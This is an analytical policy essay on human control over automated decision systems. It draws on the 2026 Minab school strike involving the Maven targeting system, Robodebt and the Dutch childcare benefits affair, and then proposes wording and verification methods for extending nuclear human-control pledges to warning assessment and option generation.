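The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which drew partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. Unnamed people familiar with the planning said Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (The Washington Post, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Senior officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

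People gave the approvals. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video covered by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A former official told The Washington Post that in the normal process, lawyers review each nominated target and a three-star commander usually approves it.

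On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media report 168 deaths.

The building once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years. A US official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. That finding did not reach the people who developed the targets. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly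 out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing the same CNN reporting, adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site but nobody had entered them in the database.

The assessment stage failed, but the best evidence suggests that people, not Maven, made the original mistake. Former officials said the base had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They thought software that compares satellite images could have caught the error if anyone had asked for that check. According to Just Security, the military inquiry was reportedly considering human error, an AI-assisted system, or both,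 though officials called an AI cause unlikely.

Automation may still have contributed through its speed. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received a new review because the operation was so fast and large. When software can rank thousands of targets in seconds, human checking becomes the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry have a reason to skip it. But people could have taken the same shortcuts with paper lists. A former Pentagon official instead blamed cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm. A former member of that staff told Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the already outdated lists of protected sites.

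The evidence on American responsibility and on the old data is strong because satellite images, video and several independent news reports agree. The evidence on Maven's part in this strike is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and former officials. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found the system's exact use in Iran unclear.

In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A database error could still explain the strike, because the missile would have been aimed at the school if someone had wrongly listed it as a target. The experts also called the school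 "clearly identifiable", according to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which suggests that checking the site again could have prevented the attack. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon's own investigator submitted a report in April, but the administration had not released it by mid-September. In a July letter, Senator Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after the intelligence warning (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

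As far as anyone outside the military can tell, the United States kept Cooper's promise that humans would make the final decisions. The directive on autonomous weapons doesn't address the stage that failed, since it covers neither Maven nor the target database. Customary law on verifying targets does address that stage, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake". No military pledge contains anything as specific as the data checks in Canada's directive on automated decisions.

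### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a data-matching scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income from the tax office. It then spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference as a possible overpayment.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and received benefits for the other half. The yearly income is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. The software would calculate that this person had A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero.

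Previously, a compliance officer often checked with the employer. Under the automated version of Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. If no evidence arrived, the system could calculate and raise the debt without any officer looking at the case, so that no human decided, even formally. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission heard witnesses under oath, obtained internal documents, and reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The court record and the official inquiry make this the best documented of the six cases.

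In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would have applied to these cases, because no human took part in the decision and a debt has legal effects for the person who must repay it. The EU AI Act might not have applied, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a rule to divide income by 26. Adding an approval step would have done little good, because the error was in the rule for assessing income. During Robodebt's early phase, staff raised debts by hand with the same averaging method and got the same wrong answers. Officials had chosen this method even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not fit the law.

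### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The model did part of the assessment, but officials authorized stopping or reclaiming the money.

Officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. They often demanded the full amount back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that reviewers received no explanation of why an application had scored high. Without one, an official can open the file but doesn't know what to look for, and may take a high score as a sign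 of guilt.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The government resigned the next month. The committee mostly blamed people, including ministers, legislators and judges who had written, tolerated or upheld an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Some of the worst cases began with fraud investigations into childcare agencies and had little to do with the model. The software helped select people for officials to examine, and officials and courts then decided how harshly to treat them.

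Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, it would cover the model's part, because reviewers would have to be able to interpret a score. It would not have softened the repayment rule, which no text on human control of AI addresses.

| Case | Who formally decided | Where it failed | Text that comes closest today | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Nobody; an officer rejected the warning | Sensing and machine assessment | 2022 formula on "informing and executing" | Testimony of those involved |
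| Patriot, 2003 | The crew (Tornado); an officer unintentionally (F/A-18) | Assessment | US directive on autonomy in weapon systems | Official inquiries |
| Gaza | Officers | Assessment, according to the officers | Duty to verify targets | Unnamed officers; the army denies key points |
| Minab, 2026 | Commanders | Assessment | Duty to verify targets | Unnamed officials, imagery, UN-backed experts |
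| Robodebt | Often nobody | Assessment | GDPR, Article 22 | Court ruling, royal commission |
| Dutch benefits | Officials | Assessment and authorization | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Parliamentary and regulatory inquiries |

### How often such failures happen

Only the Patriot inquiry gave a useful estimate of how many chances the system had to make an error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The Defense Science Board reasoned that Patriots had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could kill people. Relative to that number of chances, the system was extremely accurate, but the crew had no way to recognize the rare wrong classification.

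*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyzed civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia around the time the military introduced an early version of Maven. Harm increased, and the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This undercuts the claim that such software makes strikes safer, but it doesn't prove that Maven made them more dangerous, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes rose sharply.

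### Where the cases fit the experiments

The loss of the Tornado closely resembles the laboratory results. Skitka's students followed most of a computer's wrong instructions even though the gauges in front of them were correct. The Patriot crew had less to check against and little time, and they had been trained to trust the machine. The officers' account of Gaza also fits, but its central figure is disputed, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

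Petrov's decision is harder to explain, because he couldn't see the missiles himself, and people in that position should find wrong advice difficult to resist. He did have an engineer's doubt about a new system and an idea of what a nuclear attack would look like. That suggests background knowledge can partly replace raw data, which would be encouraging for leaders who see only a final assessment. But this is only one case, Petrov was far from certain, and he later said that another officer on that shift might have passed on the alarm.

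Minab fits the experiments on automation bias least well. Most of them asked whether people trust software too much, but at Minab software reportedly warned that the data were old and commanders went ahead anyway. The West Point cadets also rejected a lot of correct advice, but they were unsure about a picture, while the commanders reportedly skipped a check to save time. Kahn and colleagues would class an error like this as organizational rather than individual. An experiment on analysts at their screens would have missed it, because the people who chose to bypass the warnings outranked the analysts.

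## How the wording could be extended to the uncovered stages

A promise that people will make the final decision did not protect the school in Minab, and it could do even less to protect a head of state from a false warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a command chain in which software does everything from processing satellite and radar data to sending the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader is still "in the loop" but knows only what the system has supplied.

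Retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, also worries more about the earlier stages than about the launch itself. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe to be true. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already criticized existing initiatives for neglecting decision-support systems. Proposals to fill the gap differ mainly in what they would regulate: the actions people take, the evidence and time they have, the probability of an accident, or the equipment.

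### A published list of critical actions

France, the United Kingdom and the United States could make their 2022 pledge more precise without rewording it, by publishing a list of the actions they consider "critical". Su and colleagues want states to clarify how human oversight would work across different nuclear functions, and such a list would be the most direct way to do so. It might include confirming an attack, raising the alert level, removing an option from those shown to the President, and composing the launch order.

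Governments have already published parts of how they make nuclear decisions. The United States has described who nominates nuclear targets and who approves the plans, and India has described its two nuclear councils. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine mentions receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a threat conventional weapons pose. A government could extend its pledge by stating which of the steps it has made public are reserved for people.

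The main objection to listing the steps that need a person is secrecy. An adversary could use the list to guess which steps don't, and so where forged data might go unnoticed. Brief entries would reduce this risk, since "confirming an attack" doesn't reveal how many officers do it or what they look at. A list could also backfire if officials felt free to automate everything that wasn't on it. They might leave out the merging of radar and satellite data as a technical matter, although it determines what an officer later confirms.

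A list would identify where a person must act but not what the person must do there. *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026), by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, addresses the second question. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Jiang urged the US and Chinese governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise, each could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy.

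That would be more useful than a list but harder to negotiate. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that academics still debate what the phrase means. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams in a long-running expert dialogue, which included Sisson and Jiang, decided to write parallel glossaries, one for each side. These help negotiators understand each other, but a joint pledge needs a single meaning.

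### Rules for particular stages

Governments could also write a different rule for each stage. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association proposed that states not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive" targeting once a nuclear war has begun. Both bans would apply to option generation. A matching rule for assessment would bar anyone from treating an attack as confirmed based on AI output alone.

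Separate rules for each stage can fit the work better than one word like "control". Machines already do most of the sensing, so a rule for that stage might only require them to preserve the raw data. Assessment needs a person who can question the machine's conclusions, and option generation needs someone who can add options the machine left out.

Lin would be less strict about war plans. He considers AI less risky when people have time to review its output, so he is more comfortable with AI that helps select targets in advance than with AI that selects them during a crisis. The experiments partly support him, since the West Point cadets did well when they could check the advice. But Minab suggests that having time to review a target doesn't mean anyone will. A rule that allows AI in advance planning should also require someone to recheck each target on a fixed schedule.

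Lin adds that AI is better suited to tasks with a clear right answer, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, than to judging an adversary's intent or recommending a course of action. By that standard, much of option generation is a poor candidate for automation. Assessment is mixed, because whether a radar track is a missile has a clear right answer, but whether a single missile is the start of a larger attack may become clear only when it is too late.

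The bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have covered option generation. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes it as a ban on federal funding for autonomous weapons that select, engage or launch at nuclear targets without "meaningful human control". The bill defines that phrase as direct human involvement in determining the targets and the time, location and manner of use. A president who approved a strike package that software had assembled might not meet this definition, because the software would have determined the targets.

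The bill is therefore much more demanding than Section 1638, but it still doesn't regulate how anyone establishes that an attack is under way. And because it applies to autonomous weapons, it might not cover a planning program that only gives advice.

Guerra supports the bill but warns that humans could end up approving whatever the software produces with little scrutiny. A law would also weaken the United States' position in negotiations with China, because while human control is only a policy, the United States can offer to make it binding in return for something from China. Guerra thought in 2024 that serious talks were too doubtful for this to matter much, but the argument is stronger now that the two governments have agreed to hold an AI dialogue.

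Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposed a similar red line. Although this is formally another rule about authorization, it would also protect the rival's sensing and assessment, because an intruder in a warning network could feed it false data or blind it. The drawback is that countries would have to limit their automated cyber defenses, which might otherwise strike back at a nuclear network before anyone noticed. Baptista and Chen report that neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

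### More time and a second source

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, addresses launch narrowly, saying that an automated system should never make the final decision. Its section on disarmament contains a more useful request, which is that states extend decision time and move away from launching on warning. An officer with an hour instead of three minutes can call the radar site, wait for another satellite pass and wake up a colleague. Governments could also write a rule about time without having to define AI.

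But a minimum decision time could force a change in nuclear strategy. A government that promised to wait longer than a missile takes to arrive would give up the option of launching before impact. Lin notes that the pressure to launch on warning comes largely from missiles that an attacker could destroy in their silos, and that a state without such missiles would face less of it. Congress has set a minimum number of these missiles, so the United States can't simply give them up. China may be adding to the pressure. Su and colleagues quote a retired officer of its missile force who claimed that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads land.

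Requiring a second, independent source would be less burdensome. AI could defeat the purpose of the existing American two-sensor rule without breaking it if one program merged the data from both sensors and an officer saw only the result.

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American command computer, which then reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI merging all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Someone had to check information outside that data to recognize the mistake. A rule requiring only "two sources" would therefore be too weak. It should also require that the second source reach the officer without passing through the software that issued the warning.

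Lin thinks software could resolve conflicting signals more quickly, which would give a leader more time to think. This rule would let the officer use that software as long as a separate source remained.

### A limit on the probability of an accident

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) doubt that requiring a human is the right place to start. They want the United States and China to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. Each government would then decide how to stay below it.

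Saltini and Pan borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features for reactors. A 1975 study showed how to calculate the probability of whole sequences of failures, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led regulators to use such calculations more widely. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan illustrate the approach with a rule for skydivers. The parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but either a rip cord or an automatic device may open it.

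For nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. With invented numbers, a tree for a false attack report might look like this:

- The AI reports an attack that isn't happening once in 10 years.
- Backup systems fail to correct the report 1 time in 100.
- Officers who check the source data miss the error 8 times in 100.
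- A leader who receives the resulting recommendation orders a launch 1 time in 1,000.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.001, or 0.8 in 10 million per year, just within the limit. The 8 percent is about the rate at which the West Point cadets followed wrong advice. If the officers instead missed 65 percent of errors, as the students in the flight simulator did, the risk would be 6.5 in 10 million, far above the limit. Both command posts would equally satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop.

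The method covers every stage from the false signal to the order, and it counts human review as a safeguard only for the errors people would catch. But the multiplication above assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The backup systems and the officers might both mistake a training tape for a real attack, which would make the true risk much higher. There have also been few nuclear crises to learn from, whereas reactor engineers have decades of operating records.

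Saltini and Pan concede that their techniques are weak at measuring human and organizational failures, which were reportedly decisive at Minab. They also accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. Even then, they think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is fair, but governments would still lack a usable rule.

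A numerical limit could even justify removing people if tests suggested that the software did better alone. But Saltini and Pan want the two governments to build on their promise of human control, and reactor regulators still require several layers of protection. The calculation is probably most useful for testing whether the people in a warning center improve safety.

### Rules about systems

Some proposals regulate equipment instead of decisions. The Arms Control Association wants AI that assists early warning and launch systems to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. It also proposes automated "firebreaks", which would block any step toward nuclear use that a human had not approved. Its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on how to build these firebreaks. Guerra would separate early warning from the rest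 of nuclear command and have a person carry the output from one system to the other.

Engineers can leave out a connection more easily than they can build in good judgment, and a rule requiring disconnection would hold however tired or trusting the operators were. But the rule would only stop a machine from launching, and the machine's output could still mislead someone who can launch. The fully automated advice chain that Lin describes could satisfy the rule, because it ends with a recommendation to a human. Guerra's proposal puts a person in a better place, but that person could copy a conclusion from one screen to another without checking it, so the rule would need to require them to examine the evidence.

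The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" has the same weakness as "critical", since every government will consider its own integration careful. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value depends on governments turning it into rules (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

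Rules about nuclear systems also don't cover risks that begin outside those systems. Shanahan includes conventional surveillance and decision-support systems among those that shape what nuclear commanders believe. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If the satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war, even though no AI was part of nuclear command.

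Defining AI is another problem. Lin describes machine learning as another way of programming computers, which could appear anywhere a computer does, including the auto-complete function in the software that staff use to write reports. A ban on AI in nuclear systems could therefore prohibit auto-complete but allow an old program with fixed rules to declare an attack. Software without AI can also cause harm, as Robodebt did with simple arithmetic. Drafters could avoid the problem by regulating what the software does, for instance by covering any program that classifies an object as an attack.

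### Redrafting the Lima sentence

The Lima statement of 2024 promises human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Three added sentences could extend it to assessment and option generation. They refer to "software", so negotiators wouldn't have to define AI or "super intelligence", and they avoid the disputed term NC3.

**Step 1: "Nobody may treat an attack as confirmed until a person has examined the sensor data, and not only the software's conclusion, and judged the attack to be real."**

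If the wording also required a human to confirm an attack, China and the United States could no longer let software do so, and they would lose some of the few minutes they have to respond. The United States could keep its automatic alerts, because an alert is not a confirmation. Its practice of calling the sensor sites and relying on a commander's judgment would probably comply too.

A command post where officers see only an AI's interpretation of the data would breach the rule. According to the Arms Control Association, the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret vast streams of data. He did not say whether that includes missile warning. Even less is public about China's command posts. If Russia joined, it would have to explain Perimeter, which Guerra describes as a semi-autonomous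 retaliation system. Perimeter would breach the rule if its sensors, rather than people, established that an attack had taken place.

**Step 2: "A person must review every proposed response before it reaches the leader, and the proposals must always include waiting."**

The extended wording would slow the governments somewhat during a crisis. Prepared American strike options would probably comply, because people already vet and approve them. Software that re-ranked the options as new intelligence arrived and sent them straight to the President's emergency conference would not comply. It is not publicly known whether either country has such software.

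The clause on waiting addresses a problem that a reviewer might overlook. The Arms Control Association warned in its September editorial that commanders might receive menus of responses that leave out creative, human-centered solutions. However, the clause guarantees only one alternative, waiting, and planners could still present it as hopeless.

**Step 3: "At least one source of evidence must reach the person who confirms an attack without passing through the software that issued the warning."**

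The governments would have to keep separate displays, telephone lines and perhaps older radars, and would lose part of the savings from a single merged picture. The American two-sensor rule would satisfy the sentence if an officer could see one of the streams separately, but a system that merged both before anyone looked would breach it.

| Version of the Lima statement | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution |
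|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |
| After step 1 | Silent | Named | Silent | Named | Silent |
| After step 2 | Silent | Named | Named | Named | Silent |
| After step 3 | Implied | Named | Named | Named | Silent |

Sensing becomes "implied" because the last sentence requires a separate source of data but lets machines collect it. The redraft would still be a political statement without legal force. It would also be hard to extend to South Asia, where the time to assess an incoming missile can be under a minute. Nobody could examine data from two sources in that time, so Pakistan would have to give up responding before impact or decline to join.

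### The case for a narrow pledge

Governments may not accept anything like the redraft, and a short promise that Washington and Beijing have already made could be worth more than a longer one they would both refuse. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called China's 2024 agreement "a valuable first step" and said much work remained. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, recommended that President Trump reaffirm human control and then move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. On this view, a narrow pledge allows discussion to continue while officials work out the details.

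But the narrow pledge was easy to make because governments gave up little by making it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to hand launch decisions to anyone or anything else, and quotes a study that found decades of automation in nuclear command but no autonomy. If that is right, the Lima statement mostly prohibits something nobody was planning. It could matter more later, because Guerra notes that the United States could adopt a system for automatic retaliation if confidence in its ability to strike back declined.

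The diplomatic record also only partly supports the idea that states will accept nothing broader. Three nuclear-armed states wrote the broad formula on "informing and executing" themselves, although the word "critical" made it easier to accept. Nuclear-armed states seem willing to make promises that are broad and vague or narrow and clear, but none has accepted one that is both as broad and as specific as the redraft.

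Military advantage is a more serious obstacle. Guerra describes the basic dilemma of nuclear command as keeping the weapons always ready for a leader's order while ensuring that nobody ever uses them by mistake. More human checks make a mistaken launch less likely but could delay an intended one. Su and colleagues describe how fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike can push states toward more automation. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* adds that operators who accept one AI recommendation after another may simply be much better at targeting than before.

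That last possibility is a reasonable argument for AI in conventional targeting, where a military can compare results over many strikes. The argument is much weaker for nuclear warning, because one false confirmation could be catastrophic. A state with submarines that can survive a first strike has less to lose by waiting, although better AI for finding submarines could reduce that advantage.

Governments may also be reluctant to commit while the technology is changing quickly. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but overstated, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. An agreement reached now would govern capabilities that remain in flux "for years rather than months". The redraft should age better than a ban on particular models, since it regulates what people must see and review.

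A government could also adopt the three sentences without waiting for a rival to do so. Lin thinks agreements to limit military AI are unlikely, partly because governments couldn't verify them and partly because they would have to give up useful capabilities. But he says a state can reduce the danger from its own AI through restraint, even though it can't remove the danger from an adversary's AI by itself. A false alarm in American software could lead the United States into a nuclear war whatever China had promised, so the United States has a reason to keep a person checking the data even if China doesn't.

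## How compliance could be checked

Lin's objection that governments couldn't verify limits on military AI is stronger for some promises than for others. Suppose an inspector visits the benefit agency, which says that an officer decides every claim. The agency's rules would show that a human step exists, and a login record would show that someone took it in a particular case. But neither would show whether the officer's judgment made a difference, because both would look the same if the officer had approved every suspension without opening a file.

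For nuclear weapons, governments have so far offered outsiders little more than statements that the step exists.

### Why checking is hard

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that inspecting an armed drone reveals little about whether a human controls its attacks. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the software differs. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, but too many countries already own such drones for a ban to be realistic.

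Advisory software is even harder to check, because there is no weapon to inspect. An update could turn a program that displays radar tracks into one that warns that an attack is under way, without changing the screens or the officers who watch them.

Secrecy also makes compliance in NC3 hard to check. Su and colleagues say its structure is opaque and varies greatly between states. Governments have a legitimate reason for the secrecy, since an adversary who knew which officer confirms a warning would know whom to deceive or kill. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

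### What an outsider can see at each stage

Outsiders can see much of the equipment used for sensing. Early-warning radars are enormous and satellites can be tracked, so rivals know roughly what a state can detect. They can't see how much the software filters signals before they reach a person.

Assessment happens indoors and leaves few traces. Procurement notices may show that a military has bought software for interpreting images, and a change in alert level after a harmless rocket launch would suggest that a person or a system misread the launch. A very fast reaction could also point to the use of AI, but a well-trained crew can react quickly too.

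For option generation, the best evidence available to outsiders is probably the pace of work. Altmann suggests that investigators look for drone swarms that split into more groups than human operators could plausibly control. The same reasoning applies to target lists, but it can mislead. Reviewing each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war for half an hour would have taken about 500 hours, which 21 people working around the clock could have done in a day. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war.

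At the authorization stage, outsiders can read the laws and doctrine that name the person in charge, but they can seldom see that person decide. Execution is the most visible stage because outsiders can observe missile launches and bomb craters, but they can't tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

The stages that the pledges cover least are also among the hardest to observe, so most of the methods below depend on a state examining itself or opening its records.

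### Published doctrine and national reports

The easiest method is to ask governments to describe what they do. In the national reports to the 2026 NPT conference, the only evidence that a human step exists is the government's own statement that it does.

A published statement can still be useful if it is specific. A legislator, a journalist or a former officer could contradict a government that wrote that two officers examine the radar data before anyone reports an attack, but nobody can contradict a promise that human judgment plays "a decisive role". In its September editorial, the Arms Control Association called for military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits of their practices.

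A government can defeat this method by lying, but vagueness is easier and carries less risk.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state has independent experts with security clearances look for ways its nuclear weapons could go off by accident, through a mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US group, campaigns for such reviews. Its paper *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including coded locks on weapons and a rule that no single person can launch one.

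The United States has carried out two failsafe reviews of its nuclear command and control, and *Failsafe Reviews* (Jaffery, 2026) describes it as the only country to have done so voluntarily. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead the first. The government later adopted improvements identified by her review, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. Congress ordered the second in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

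The second review's mandate covered nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems for "tactical warning/attack assessment", so the reviewers could examine sensing and assessment, which several national pledges don't mention. People with such access could check whether a human step exists and, by testing the staff, whether it helps.

Outsiders learn much less from a review than the state that conducts it. Jaffery argues that a Chinese review would ease American concerns about China's lack of transparency, but also that each state should decide whether to publish its findings. If China kept everything secret, the United States would learn only that a review had taken place. That might show that China takes accidents somewhat seriously, but it would not show who checks a warning.

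In a statement, the European Leadership Network (2026) urged all nuclear-armed countries to strengthen their safeguards, possibly through such reviews, and stressed that this requires no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". Without these requirements, reviews are politically easy, but a rival has little reason to trust the results. As a compromise, a country could publish a short summary of which stages the reviewers examined and whether they tested officers with false data, while keeping the results secret.

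AI also makes reviews go out of date sooner. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews, a period in which a locking device may change little. A classifier might change several times in one year, so reviews of AI would need to take place after major software updates rather than on a fixed schedule.

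### Audit by legislators

Legislators can demand information that no foreign inspector would get. In the United States, Basumallik and colleagues describe three reporting duties that Congress has attached to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons:

- The 2024 defense act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.
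- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

These duties let Congress check whether officials followed the approval process, but not whether a commander in the field exercised judgment. The rule on waivers also has a loophole, because the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update in such cases.

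The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The assessment could therefore miss the systems that matter most, such as a program that interprets missile warnings for a few dozen officers. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems with few users.

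Congress could check compliance by extending the reviews it already requires for nuclear programs. A statute published on GovInfo requires the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, to review certain nuclear reports for accuracy and completeness. The commander of US nuclear forces must also independently assess each year how progress on procurement affects operations. Congress could also require the commander to certify that a person examines the sensor data before anyone reports an attack. Auditors with security clearances could then visit the warning centers to verify this.

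Such audits need staff as well as legal authority. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The audits also depend on a legislature that can embarrass its own government, which neither China nor Russia has.

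### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A reviewer could refuse to clear a drone whose operator can't cancel an attack, so the review can establish that the design includes a human step.

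States carry out these reviews themselves, but few are known to do so systematically, and they don't have to publish them. A state might also decide that software which only ranks targets is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare, and so skip the review. A review normally comes before use, so it can't show what an operator did on a given day. If a military changes the software afterwards, the earlier finding means little unless the military reviews the software again.

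### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks after they happen instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. They wanted a treaty under which a person must choose every target and start every attack, and a treaty organization that could ask for proof. For a remotely controlled drone, the system would work as follows:

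1. The control console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software calculates a "hash" of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of it. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A device at the console stores the hash with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public. It sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs the moment of firing.
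4. Inspectors collect the hashes during periodic visits. The state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organization asks for the record of a particular attack and calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

Timestamps can also show that an operator's command didn't cause a shot, for example if the drone fired at 14:03:07 and the console issued its code at 14:03:09.

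In his later article, Altmann adds that the organization could choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. It would wait until the information no longer mattered for the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. But nobody seems to have put the whole scheme into service. In 2024 he still considered it a concept that needed testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

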